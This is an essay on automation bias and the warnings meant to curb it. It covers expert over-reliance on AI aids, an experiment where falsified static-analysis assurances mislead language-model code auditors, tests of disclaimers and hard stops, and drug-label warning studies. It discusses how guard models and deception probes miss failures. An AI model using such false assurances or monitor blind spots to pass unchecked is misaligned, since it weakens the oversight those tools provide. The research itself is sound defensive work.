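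In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI predictions. The AI improved their estimates overall, but about 7 percent of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Participants relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their first estimates.

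Being responsible for the result may help if people feel responsible. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights, with no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

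Over-reliance may also have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. If the source matters little, a safety team should worry as much about a colleague's unexplained "looks fine" as about a transcript the tool didn't flag.

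### Experts doing their own work

Experts may be more careful when real patients or passengers depend on them than they are in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that published studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias at all. The experiments also include far more errors than a good tool would make, because otherwise there would be too few to study. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, for example, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

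The strongest evidence for the objection is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two people. Sánchez reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent, while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that came to light between screenings, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 with standard reading.

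MASAI shows that an aid can take over part of a human check without more cancers being missed. But the AI looked for the disease the women were being screened for, so the trial provides little evidence about using a tool outside its scope. An overall improvement can also hide worse performance on the cases the aid misses, as it did in the simulated flight.

Another study of doctors treating real patients points the other way. Four Polish centers introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. Changes in the mix of patients could explain some of the decline. If the AI caused it, relying on an aid can weaken people's own checking even when the aid isn't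 in use, and even when they are treating real patients.

The size of the effects in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to their size in ordinary work. Experts are still likely to be affected to some degree, since pilots and people who read scans for cancer were affected on tasks from their own professions, but nobody's safety was at stake in those tests.

### When the user of the tool is an AI

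Language models increasingly use the output of other tools, and they too can over-rely on it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to decide whether short pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. Along with the code, each model received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines a program without running it. A note might state whether the program checks a number before using it.

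The researchers falsified some of these notes. The false notes were either false assurances that flawed code contained the check it lacked, or false alarms that fixed code lacked the check programmers had added. A model could detect either kind by reading the code. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

False assurances misled many of the models. One DeepSeek model found 75 percent of the flaws with true notes but 64 percent with false assurances. In a further test of seven models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. With false alarms, the DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79 percent of the fixed code, up from 67 percent with true notes, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found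 it.

Some models call nearly all code vulnerable, so a false alarm has little room to change their answers. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's answers toward what the note claimed:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers code with a flaw and the second covers fixed code. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, *A* would be zero. Across the seven new models it averaged 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, so false assurances swayed them more. *A* still doesn't completely remove the effect of a model's general tendency to call code vulnerable or safe, since a model that calls everything vulnerable has little room to move further in that direction.

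The models could often have caught the false assurances if they had checked them. During the audits, the DeepSeek model disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79 percent of the claims in the false alarms and 76 percent of those in the false assurances. The models seem to start searching when told that something is missing and tend to stop when told that it is present. The mammogram readers who resisted wrong alerts but were misled by missing ones may have behaved similarly.

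Two features of the design may exaggerate how readily the models trusted the notes. First, the prompt described the analysis as exact for the code under review, so trusting the notes was partly just following instructions. That can't explain why the models trusted assurances more than alarms, because the same description covered both. Second, true notes raised the DeepSeek model's detection of flaws by about six points over no notes, so compared with having no tool, a false assurance probably lowered detection by closer to five points than 11.

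Liu and Gao also tried several remedies. The most promising instruction rephrased each assurance as a claim to verify, but it failed on new code. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. A model first compared each note with the code, and the auditing model then saw which notes the code contradicted.

| Remedy and test | Flaws found without remedy | Flaws found with remedy | Statistically significant? |
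|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased assurances, original code | 64% | 82% | Yes |
| Rephrased assurances, new code | 38% | 45% | No |
| Separate check, new code | 54% | 66% | Yes |
| Separate check, new code, Qwen model | 78% | 84% | No |

The first three rows are for the DeepSeek model, which did no worse on true notes when the researchers added the separate check. The Qwen model may have done slightly worse. The check also doubles the number of model calls, which would add up in a system that audits a lot of code.

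Other approaches helped less. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help, even when that line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help with the false ones either, because it also removed the true ones that guided the model, and it lowered detection by ten points when the notes were true. Having the model reach its own verdict before seeing the notes gained only about five points against false assurances. In an earlier round of tests, showing the model which claims were false worked better than silently deleting them.

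These results apply more directly to guard models than to stroke software, because a guard model that labels a response "safe" gives an explicit assurance. But the separate check worked because each false note pointed to a specific line of code that a model could read. A "safe" label or an unflagged transcript gives no such location, so checking it could mean repeating the whole review.

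## Experiments on telling users a tool's limits

Telling users what a tool misses takes far less work than repeating the review. In experiments, general warnings have often changed what people think of an AI tool more than what they do with its advice. Warning people about specific weaknesses and making them think for themselves before they see the advice have both worked somewhat better. Most of these experiments tested how people respond to wrong advice, not to a missing alert, and none involved a guard model or a deception probe.

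### How to tell whether a warning works

Over-reliance is following a tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. A warning that reduces one can increase the other, so an experiment that measures only over-reliance can make a useless warning look good.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. People answered each question alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. For cases where the advice differed from the first answer, the researchers calculated

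appropriate reliance ratio = (share of helpful advice followed) / (share of unhelpful advice followed).

A ratio of 1 means people follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. Suppose they follow 60 percent of the helpful advice and 40 percent of the unhelpful advice, a ratio of 1.5. If a warning makes them follow a quarter less of both, the shares fall to 45 and 30 percent, but the ratio is still 1.5. They are more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

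### General warnings

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 online workers for two tasks: answering logic questions from the US law school admission test, and guessing the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. One group saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information" under every piece of advice. On the logic questions, this group was significantly better at choosing when to follow the advice than people who saw no disclaimer, with less over-reliance and less under-reliance. On the jar task, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task.

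The success on the logic questions could be luck, because the researchers tested three remedies on two tasks. Even if none of the remedies worked, they would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one significant result.

Other trials of general warnings are less encouraging. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and concluded that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies tested. In one randomized trial they describe, ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes made little difference to how medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but false claims written by an AI still influenced them as much as before.

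Differences in design may explain why these trials and the logic questions gave different results. Bo and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer before seeing any advice and paid a bonus for correct answers, so participants had their own answer to compare with the advice and a reason to check it. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade as users get used to it.

A warning can also fail because nobody reads it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers had little effect on 52 mostly young, technically literate people, but the study relied on self-ratings and didn't measure whether participants had noticed the disclaimers. Larger type might help people who missed a disclaimer, but not those who read it and disregarded it.

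More information about a system can even raise people's trust in it. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that four types of information all made people trust the system's recommendations more.

### Lessons and unfamiliar data

The closest thing to a test of a scope statement is an experiment in *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021). It found that people relied on a model more on data unlike its training data than on data similar to it, although models usually do worse on unfamiliar data. People may have felt less sure of their own judgment in these cases. Making them aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

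That awareness message was almost as general as "ChatGPT can make mistakes," but it gave people a reason to be more careful with some cases than others. The charts contained more information, but people had to work out what it meant for each case.

People don't necessarily make up for a model's weakness on unfamiliar data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested this on three difficult tasks and found that people working with an AI on unfamiliar examples did no better than the AI alone.

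Lessons about machine learning seem to help mainly people who are already good at the task. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave some participants a tutorial on machine learning, varying whether it was interactive and whether it covered the model they would use. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. People who were poor at the task relied on the model just as much with any tutorial as with none, which makes sense because rejecting wrong advice only helps someone who has a better answer.

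### Names and introductions

Users usually encounter a product's name and introduction before any disclaimer. In a 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90 people learned about and drove a car with the same partly automated driving system. Some heard it called AutonoDrive in an introduction that stressed what it could do, while others heard it called DriveAssist in an introduction that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibilities. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do.

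Because the name and the introduction changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name alone mattered. A driver who overestimates a system may also still watch the road. But a belief formed this early is likely to affect how people read later warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organization that posts a disclaimer usually also markets the product, and that promoting an AI tool as reliable encourages users to treat its output as already checked.

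A maker of AI safety tools could act on this with little effort. Calling a probe an "instructed-lie detector" instead of a "deception detector" would put its main limit in its name, where every user sees it.

### Telling people where a tool fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested warnings about an AI's particular weaknesses. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw those answers plus warnings about the kinds of case the AI handled badly.

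Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers told both AI groups that the AI was 90 percent accurate, but they had set its answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, two of five in one weak category and one of five in another. The third group also saw a warning beside each of the ten weak cases, for example that the model was 20 percent accurate for this type of case.

On two of the three tasks, reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement was 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 for birds. On satellite images, people scored about 90 percent alone, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference overall.

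These comparisons combine the benefit of the AI with the benefit of the warnings. People who had the AI with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without them. Blanchard and colleagues say the experiment showed improvements across all three tasks, which is more than the results support.

The warnings clearly helped with one of the weak categories, telling apart two species of woodpecker. People did this reasonably well alone but worse when they saw the AI's answers, and the warnings removed this harm. This is the experiment's best evidence that a specific warning can stop people from following a tool where it fails.

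The fake reviews show why a warning may fail even when people read it. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a person who learned that the AI was right on only 20 percent of a certain type could give the opposite answer for that type. Reversing the AI's answer on all ten of those reviews and following it on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. But accuracy on those ten hardly changed, and even the group with warnings scored below the AI's 73 percent overall. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether they should override it.

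A developer could have the same difficulty with a probe that misses spontaneous lies, because knowing about the weakness doesn't help the developer recognize such a lie in a transcript. A scope statement would be more useful if it also named a check that finds these lies.

In the woodpecker experiment, the warnings changed people's answers but did not significantly change how much they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. The AI-as-a-source warning lowered trust but did not reduce the influence of false claims. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor way to find out whether a warning works.

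Specific warnings may also reduce under-reliance. Cabrera and colleagues report that people who saw warnings on the weak cases tended to follow the AI more on the other 20 cases, apparently because its errors now looked predictable. But the significant differences on those 20 cases were between people with the AI and people without it, so the effect of the warnings needs a larger test.

Each warning in the experiment appeared beside the relevant case, so people didn't have to remember a manual or decide whether it applied. Software can show such warnings for cases it can recognize as outside its limits, such as a scan from an untested machine or a text in an unsupported language, but not for a kind of lie it fails to detect.

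### Showing how sure the tool is

Many tools give a confidence score or mark doubtful parts of an answer. Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting words that the language model had generated with lower confidence. On the logic questions, this helped people stick to their own answers when the advice was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve the reliance ratio. On the jar task, people became significantly less willing to adopt advice fully when it would have helped them.

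The highlighting may have been hard to use because it showed how likely the model was to generate each word, not whether the statement was true. A word in a true statement can have a low probability simply because a synonym would also have fit.

A list of alternatives is another way to express doubt, and it can backfire. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no help or one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the model's main diagnosis when it was wrong.

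| What the model showed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the model's explanation was correct. The radiologists may have felt that the checking was already done when the model listed five possibilities. But the main diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not always the same cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the format.

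Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, outperforming those with no help by 12.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). This seems to conflict with a large experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, in which explanations led people to follow right and wrong answers alike, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. In both experiments, the useful disclosure may have been the one that made checking easier. Radiologists can compare a chain of medical reasoning with what they already know, whereas most people can't easily judge an explanation on an unfamiliar topic but can open a link.

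### Letting people meet the tool's errors

Training can show people a tool's failures instead of describing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses. These people later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, though they still didn't always check enough. This is stronger evidence than most of the disclaimer studies provide, because the experiment measured what people did rather than how much they said they trusted the aid, but the sample was very small.

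Seeing a tool make errors can also discourage people from using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people produce diagrams with an AI that made errors 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage use more than errors on hard ones, since failing at something simple looks worse, but they found no significant difference. People may have reacted more to the number of errors than to their type.

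Training for a narrow detector ought to show developers both a kind of failure the tool catches and a kind it misses. A developer who sees only the misses may abandon a tool that works well within its scope. But if developers see only the catches, they are like the mammogram readers described earlier, who had little chance to notice that their software was now missing two-thirds of the cancers. To show both, the trainer would have to plant known failures and reveal them afterwards.

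### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change how people use advice without telling them anything more about its limits. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI advised them, identifying the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

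Some people saw the advice at once, with an explanation. In one version, the AI also stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, which made no significant difference. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The researchers first analyzed these three conditions as one group, then compared them and found no significant differences.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who faced friction. But for the complete replacement, the rate fell from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

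Friction didn't improve overall accuracy, and the published averages suggest why. About a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so readers can roughly calculate how accurate people were when the AI was right.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
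| Meals where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Friction raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by an estimated five points when the AI was right, though the fall may be due to chance. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the fall offset most of the gain. When the AI was wrong, people with friction were still far less accurate than people with no AI.

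Friction also made the system seem more complex to users. People who rated the AI as more trustworthy and pleasant to use tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction could pick the one that leads to the most over-reliance. Friction significantly helped with complete replacements only for people who enjoy effortful thinking, though it also helped others with the simpler choice of what to remove.

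Having people answer before they see a model's answer doesn't stop them from abandoning a good answer. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone first, and their final answers to the logic questions were 46 percent accurate. They would have scored 62 percent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

Another approach is to make people consider the opposite answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this as a way for people to check AI systems that know more than they do, which is known as scalable oversight. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, then let them question it about topics they knew little about. Before questioning it, half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

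Checking an answer can also mislead people. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants research the model's answers online, and participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. All of the participants had already heard that the model makes mistakes. Someone who expects an answer to be right can easily find a page that seems to confirm it, so telling people in a disclaimer to verify an answer may do little good without also telling them what would show that it is wrong.

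### Blocking the action

A hard stop is a software block that prevents an action until a condition is met, so it works even on people who ignore warnings. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard stop in a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians. It triggered when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians dropped the second order 57 percent of the time with the stop, compared with 14 percent under usual practice.

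The researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed necessary treatment for four patients, two of whom had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial measured mainly what clinicians ordered, so it can't show whether the stop would have prevented more harm than it caused. The stop changed clinicians' behavior much more than any of the disclaimers did. But it also caused the delays, because clinicians with a good reason to combine the drugs couldn't click past it as they could an ordinary alert.

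Hard stops in the software could enforce some of an AI safety tool's limits. They could block a probe from running on a model it hasn't been tested on, or prevent a team from closing a batch until someone has read a sample of the unflagged cases. But they couldn't stop a manager from concluding that the absence of flags means there are no problems.

A strict block could also leave users with less protection. If the probe were blocked from running on a new kind of model, the developer would miss even the few failures it might have caught. Letting the probe run but blocking the removal of other checks would avoid this.

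### The cost of relying too little

People often ignore good advice even without a warning. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports under-reliance rates of 41 to 42 percent and over-reliance rates of 35 to 37 percent in one task. A warning that makes people more skeptical of all advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose a person and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The person follows the tool on 80 of them before a general warning and on 60 afterwards.

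| Disagreements where the tool is right | Correct answers before the warning | Correct answers after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 74 | 58 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 of 100 | 26 | 42 |

The first row is like using a tool within its scope, and the last row is like using it far outside that scope. The same warning leads to 16 fewer correct answers in the first row and 16 more in the last. A warning that made people skeptical only outside the scope would keep the gain without the loss, which is the main argument for specific scope statements.

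Experimenters can easily miss this drawback. Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often so that they could study both, but many real tools are right much more than half the time within their scope. A disclaimer that looks harmless in such an experiment could do real damage when added to a more accurate tool.

People can under-rely on a detector in two ways. Someone who distrusts the absence of a flag does extra checking, which takes time but doesn't hide any failures. In the earlier worked example, reading all 980 unflagged cases at five minutes each would take about 82 hours. Someone who distrusts the flags themselves may dismiss real failures. The detector in that example flagged 20 cases, about half of which contained a failure, so reviewers who ignored a third of the flags would miss three or four failures.

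Warning users only that the detector is unreliable could lead them to dismiss its flags and to overlook failures in unflagged cases. A better warning would include an instruction to investigate every flag and a separate list of failures the detector may miss.

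## Before and after: what happened when drug labels and car warnings changed

Unlike most experiments on warnings, prescription records can show what doctors prescribed to their own patients for years before and after a warning appeared. Use of several drugs fell after a new warning, in one case by more than two-thirds within a year. But use often fell among patients who weren't the main focus of the warning, and other events in the same months make it hard to attribute the declines to the warnings alone.

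### Separating a warning's effect from an existing trend

Suppose 30 percent of patients with a condition take a drug, and the share falls by half a percentage point every month. After two years it has reached 18 percent, and the FDA adds a warning. The share keeps falling at the same pace and is 12 percent a year later. Average use was 24 percent before the warning and 15 percent after it, so comparing those averages would wrongly attribute the nine-point difference to the warning, when it would have occurred anyway.

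An interrupted time series avoids this mistake. Researchers fit a line to the months before the change, project it forward and compare the projection with what happened. If the share in the example had dropped to 8 percent after a year instead of the projected 12, the estimated effect would be four points. A common version of the equation is

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*D*(*t* − *T*)

Here *Y* is the share of patients taking the drug in month *t*, and *T* is the month of the warning. *D* is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards. *b*₁ is the monthly trend before the warning, *b*₂ is the jump at the warning, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend. The estimated effect *k* months after the warning is therefore *b*₂ + *b*₃*k*.

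The method's main weakness is that it can't separate the warning's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as a news story, a rival drug or a new payment rule. Researchers can partly guard against this by tracking similar drugs that got no warning. The method also assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. Use can't fall below zero, so a steep decline must eventually level off, and a warning that arrives late in a decline may look less effective than it was.

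### Cisapride

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in susceptible patients. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning on its label, and the maker sent a letter to health professionals. The warning listed diseases that made cisapride too dangerous to take and drugs that patients should not combine with it, such as the antibiotic erythromycin.

Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared the year before this change with the year after it at three sites. AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped fund the study, summarizes the results in *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26 to 24 percent at one managed care organization, from 30 to 28 percent at another and from 60 to 58 percent in a state Medicaid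 program, which insures people on low incomes. The Medicaid program had the highest rate of dangerous use and the smallest relative drop, about 3 percent, compared with 7 or 8 percent at the other two sites.

This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so even the two points may partly reflect an existing trend. *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications* (Guo, Curkendall and colleagues, 2003) did examine the trend, but it counted only cases in which a patient received cisapride and a forbidden drug at about the same time. It followed 38,757 patients in a managed care database. The share of cisapride dispensings that overlapped with a forbidden drug was only 4.5 percent in 1994 and fell to 3.2 percent by 1998. An interrupted time series analysis found a drop of about one percentage point after June 1998 and no significant effect from two label changes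 in 1995.

A one-point drop from 4 percent is proportionally much larger than a two-point drop from 60 percent, so the warning looks considerably more effective in this study than in the first. At a large New England insurer, same-day dispensing of cisapride and a forbidden drug had already been declining steadily, and it fell even further after the 1998 letter, by 66 percent.

The studies differ partly in what they count. A patient who filled a cisapride prescription every month and took erythromycin once would be a contraindicated user in a yearly count of patients, but only about one in 12 of that patient's prescriptions would be contraindicated in a count of dispensings. More importantly, Smalley and colleagues counted contraindicated diseases as well as drugs. A patient with a dangerous heart condition has it all year, and a doctor can remove the risk only by stopping cisapride, but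 a doctor who notices a contraindicated antibiotic can often choose another.

Forbidden drug pairs are also easier to catch. Most of the pairs dispensed in New England came from the same pharmacy, where a pharmacist could see both drugs but probably not the patient's diagnoses. The 1998 letter came with wide media coverage and a direct effort to alert the organizations that supply pharmacies with dispensing information. The 1995 letter was more isolated, and codispensing in New England did not visibly change after it. Pharmacies may therefore account for much of the effect that the studies attribute to the label, although none of these analyses separates the pharmacies' effect from the label's.

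### Fewer risky prescriptions, or fewer prescriptions

Results for other drugs are mixed. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a systematic review by Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) found that public health advisories often reduced a drug's use but increased patient monitoring only briefly. A fall in use can be good or bad, depending on which patients stop taking the drug or never start.

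Fluoroquinolones are antibiotics that can cause lasting nerve damage and other serious harms. The FDA warned about nerve damage in 2013. In 2016 it strengthened the boxed warning and advised doctors to limit these drugs in sinusitis, bronchitis and uncomplicated urinary infections, where the risks generally outweigh the benefits. *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings* (Sankar, Swanson and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million visits for these conditions by patients on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65.

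Doctors prescribed fluoroquinolones at 7.4 percent of visits between the 2013 and 2016 warnings and 5.4 percent after the second. But prescribing was already falling by 0.18 percentage points a month before 2013, and the decline slowed after each warning. The immediate drop linked to the 2016 warning was 0.77 points. Primary care doctors made a larger immediate cut than other doctors, by 1.34 points.

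Adjusted for the trend, estimated prescribing was 3.42 points higher after the 2013 warning than before it. A warning about nerve damage is unlikely to have made doctors prescribe more, so the increase probably comes from fitting a straight line to a decline that was already flattening out. Hospitals were also running programs to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, and the whole country got the warnings at once, so there was no unwarned region for comparison.

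All of these visits were for conditions the FDA had named, so the falling numbers do mean that doctors prescribed fluoroquinolones less for the discouraged uses. Sankar and colleagues left out complicated urinary infections, for which the drugs may still be appropriate, so their results can't show whether doctors became more selective or just prescribed less to everyone.

Montelukast, an asthma and allergy drug, provides some evidence on whether warnings affect some uses more than others. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, including suicidal thoughts, although studies disagree about whether the drug causes them. The FDA advised doctors to decide case by case whether to prescribe montelukast for asthma, and to prescribe it for hay fever only when other treatments had failed.

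*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) followed roughly 600,000 to 750,000 insured asthma patients each month. New use of montelukast fell by nearly 30 percent right after the warning and stayed down. The share of patients taking the drug fell by only about 5 percent by the end of 2022, so most people already on it seem to have continued. Some may never have heard of the warning, and others may have had no side effects and few alternatives.

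The decline appeared in every age group and in patients with milder and more severe asthma. Shanmugam and colleagues conclude that the FDA may find it hard to aim a warning at particular patients. That is reasonable, but the study covered only asthma, not hay fever, for which the FDA had discouraged the drug most strongly. Doctors may have distinguished more between the two conditions than among asthma patients.

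The warning also came in the same month as the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept many patients away from their doctors. Use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the decline in overall use. It could explain part of the early fall in new prescriptions, since patients usually need a consultation to start a drug but often not to refill one. But new use was still low two years later, when access to care had largely recovered.

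### A warning that may have cost lives

In November 2007, the FDA reported possible suicidal thoughts and erratic behavior in people taking varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) measured the response to these warnings in Medicaid and in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans.

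| | Early 2008 | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHA patients taking varenicline, per quarter | 32,581 | 10,182 | −68.7% |
| VHA patients using nicotine replacement, per quarter | 55,728 | 73,629 | +32.1% |
| Medicaid varenicline prescriptions, per quarter | 109,308 | 67,761 | −38.0% |

The VHA went well beyond the FDA's warning by requiring doctors to assess veterans for suicide risk before prescribing varenicline and during treatment. Desai and colleagues think these extra steps explain why use fell further there than in Medicaid. The VHA was also under unusual pressure, because newspaper reports had led to a congressional hearing with "Suicide-Inducing Drug" in its title. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the extra fall came from the rules and how much from the publicity.

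A large randomized trial published in 2016, which included smokers with psychiatric disorders, found no significant increase in psychiatric problems with varenicline compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December. If the trial is right, most of the patients who avoided varenicline because of the warning could have taken it safely. Some used nicotine replacement instead, but varenicline is more effective at helping people quit.

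Desai and colleagues estimate that 411,712 more veterans would have received varenicline between 2009 and 2016 if use had stayed at its 2008 level. Assuming that 4.99 percent of them would have quit smoking, about 20,500 people missed the chance to quit, and 454 may have died. The direction of this estimate is more convincing than its size, because the quit and death rates come from other groups of patients, and they attribute the whole decline to the warnings, though interest in a new drug can fade without any warning. The estimate may also count some people more than once, because the VHA data include a patient in every quarter in which they received the drug.

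Desai and colleagues argue that the estimate may still be too low, because use was rising quickly before 2008 and they assumed it would have stopped growing. They also didn't estimate any harm from smoking other than death. Judged by prescription counts alone, this warning would have looked like one of the most successful.

### Anemia drugs: a signature or a payment rule

Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs) make the bone marrow produce more red blood cells. Doctors give them to dialysis patients and to some cancer patients whose chemotherapy has caused anemia. The FDA issued boxed warnings in March 2007 because trials had linked high doses to deaths, heart attacks and blood clots, and to faster tumor growth in cancer patients.

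Dialysis clinics hardly responded to the warning. Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, found that the average weekly dose was 7 percent lower in the 30 months after the warning than in the 30 months before it. But their interrupted time series showed the dose changing at almost the same gentle rate in both periods, with no significant drop between them. The estimated drop in the weekly dose was 882 units, with a margin of error that ran from a fall of about 2,400 units, or 12 percent, to a small rise. The warning may therefore have had a modest effect that the study couldn't detect.

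In cancer care, use fell sharply. Thamer and colleagues point to a stricter requirement there, where doctors had to discuss the risks with each patient and document the discussion on a signed form. This would be encouraging for anyone hoping to make a scope statement work, because a form takes little effort and a signature shows that someone at least saw it.

Thamer and colleagues date the form to March 2007, but the FDA's *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)* shows that the agency approved the program containing it in February 2010 and that the program was not fully in force until 2011. Most of the fall had happened by then, so the form could not have caused it. The FDA found that the program had "minimal impact" on the trends and ended it in 2017.

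Vega, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Trends in Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agent Use and Blood Transfusions for Chemotherapy-Induced Anemia*, using the records of 1.8 million Medicare patients. The share of chemotherapy courses that included an ESA fell by nine percentage points before the program began and didn't change when it ended.

Medicare's payment rules fit the timing better. In July 2007 Medicare stopped paying for ESAs in cancer patients unless their hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was below 10 grams per deciliter. A clinic that ignored the limit would have had to pay for the drug itself. Dialysis clinics could still bill for each dose, and these drugs made up about 22 percent of their income, by one government estimate.

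| Setting | Financial reason to use more | Signed form in 2007 | Use after the 2007 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis, Medicare | Yes | No | No significant change |
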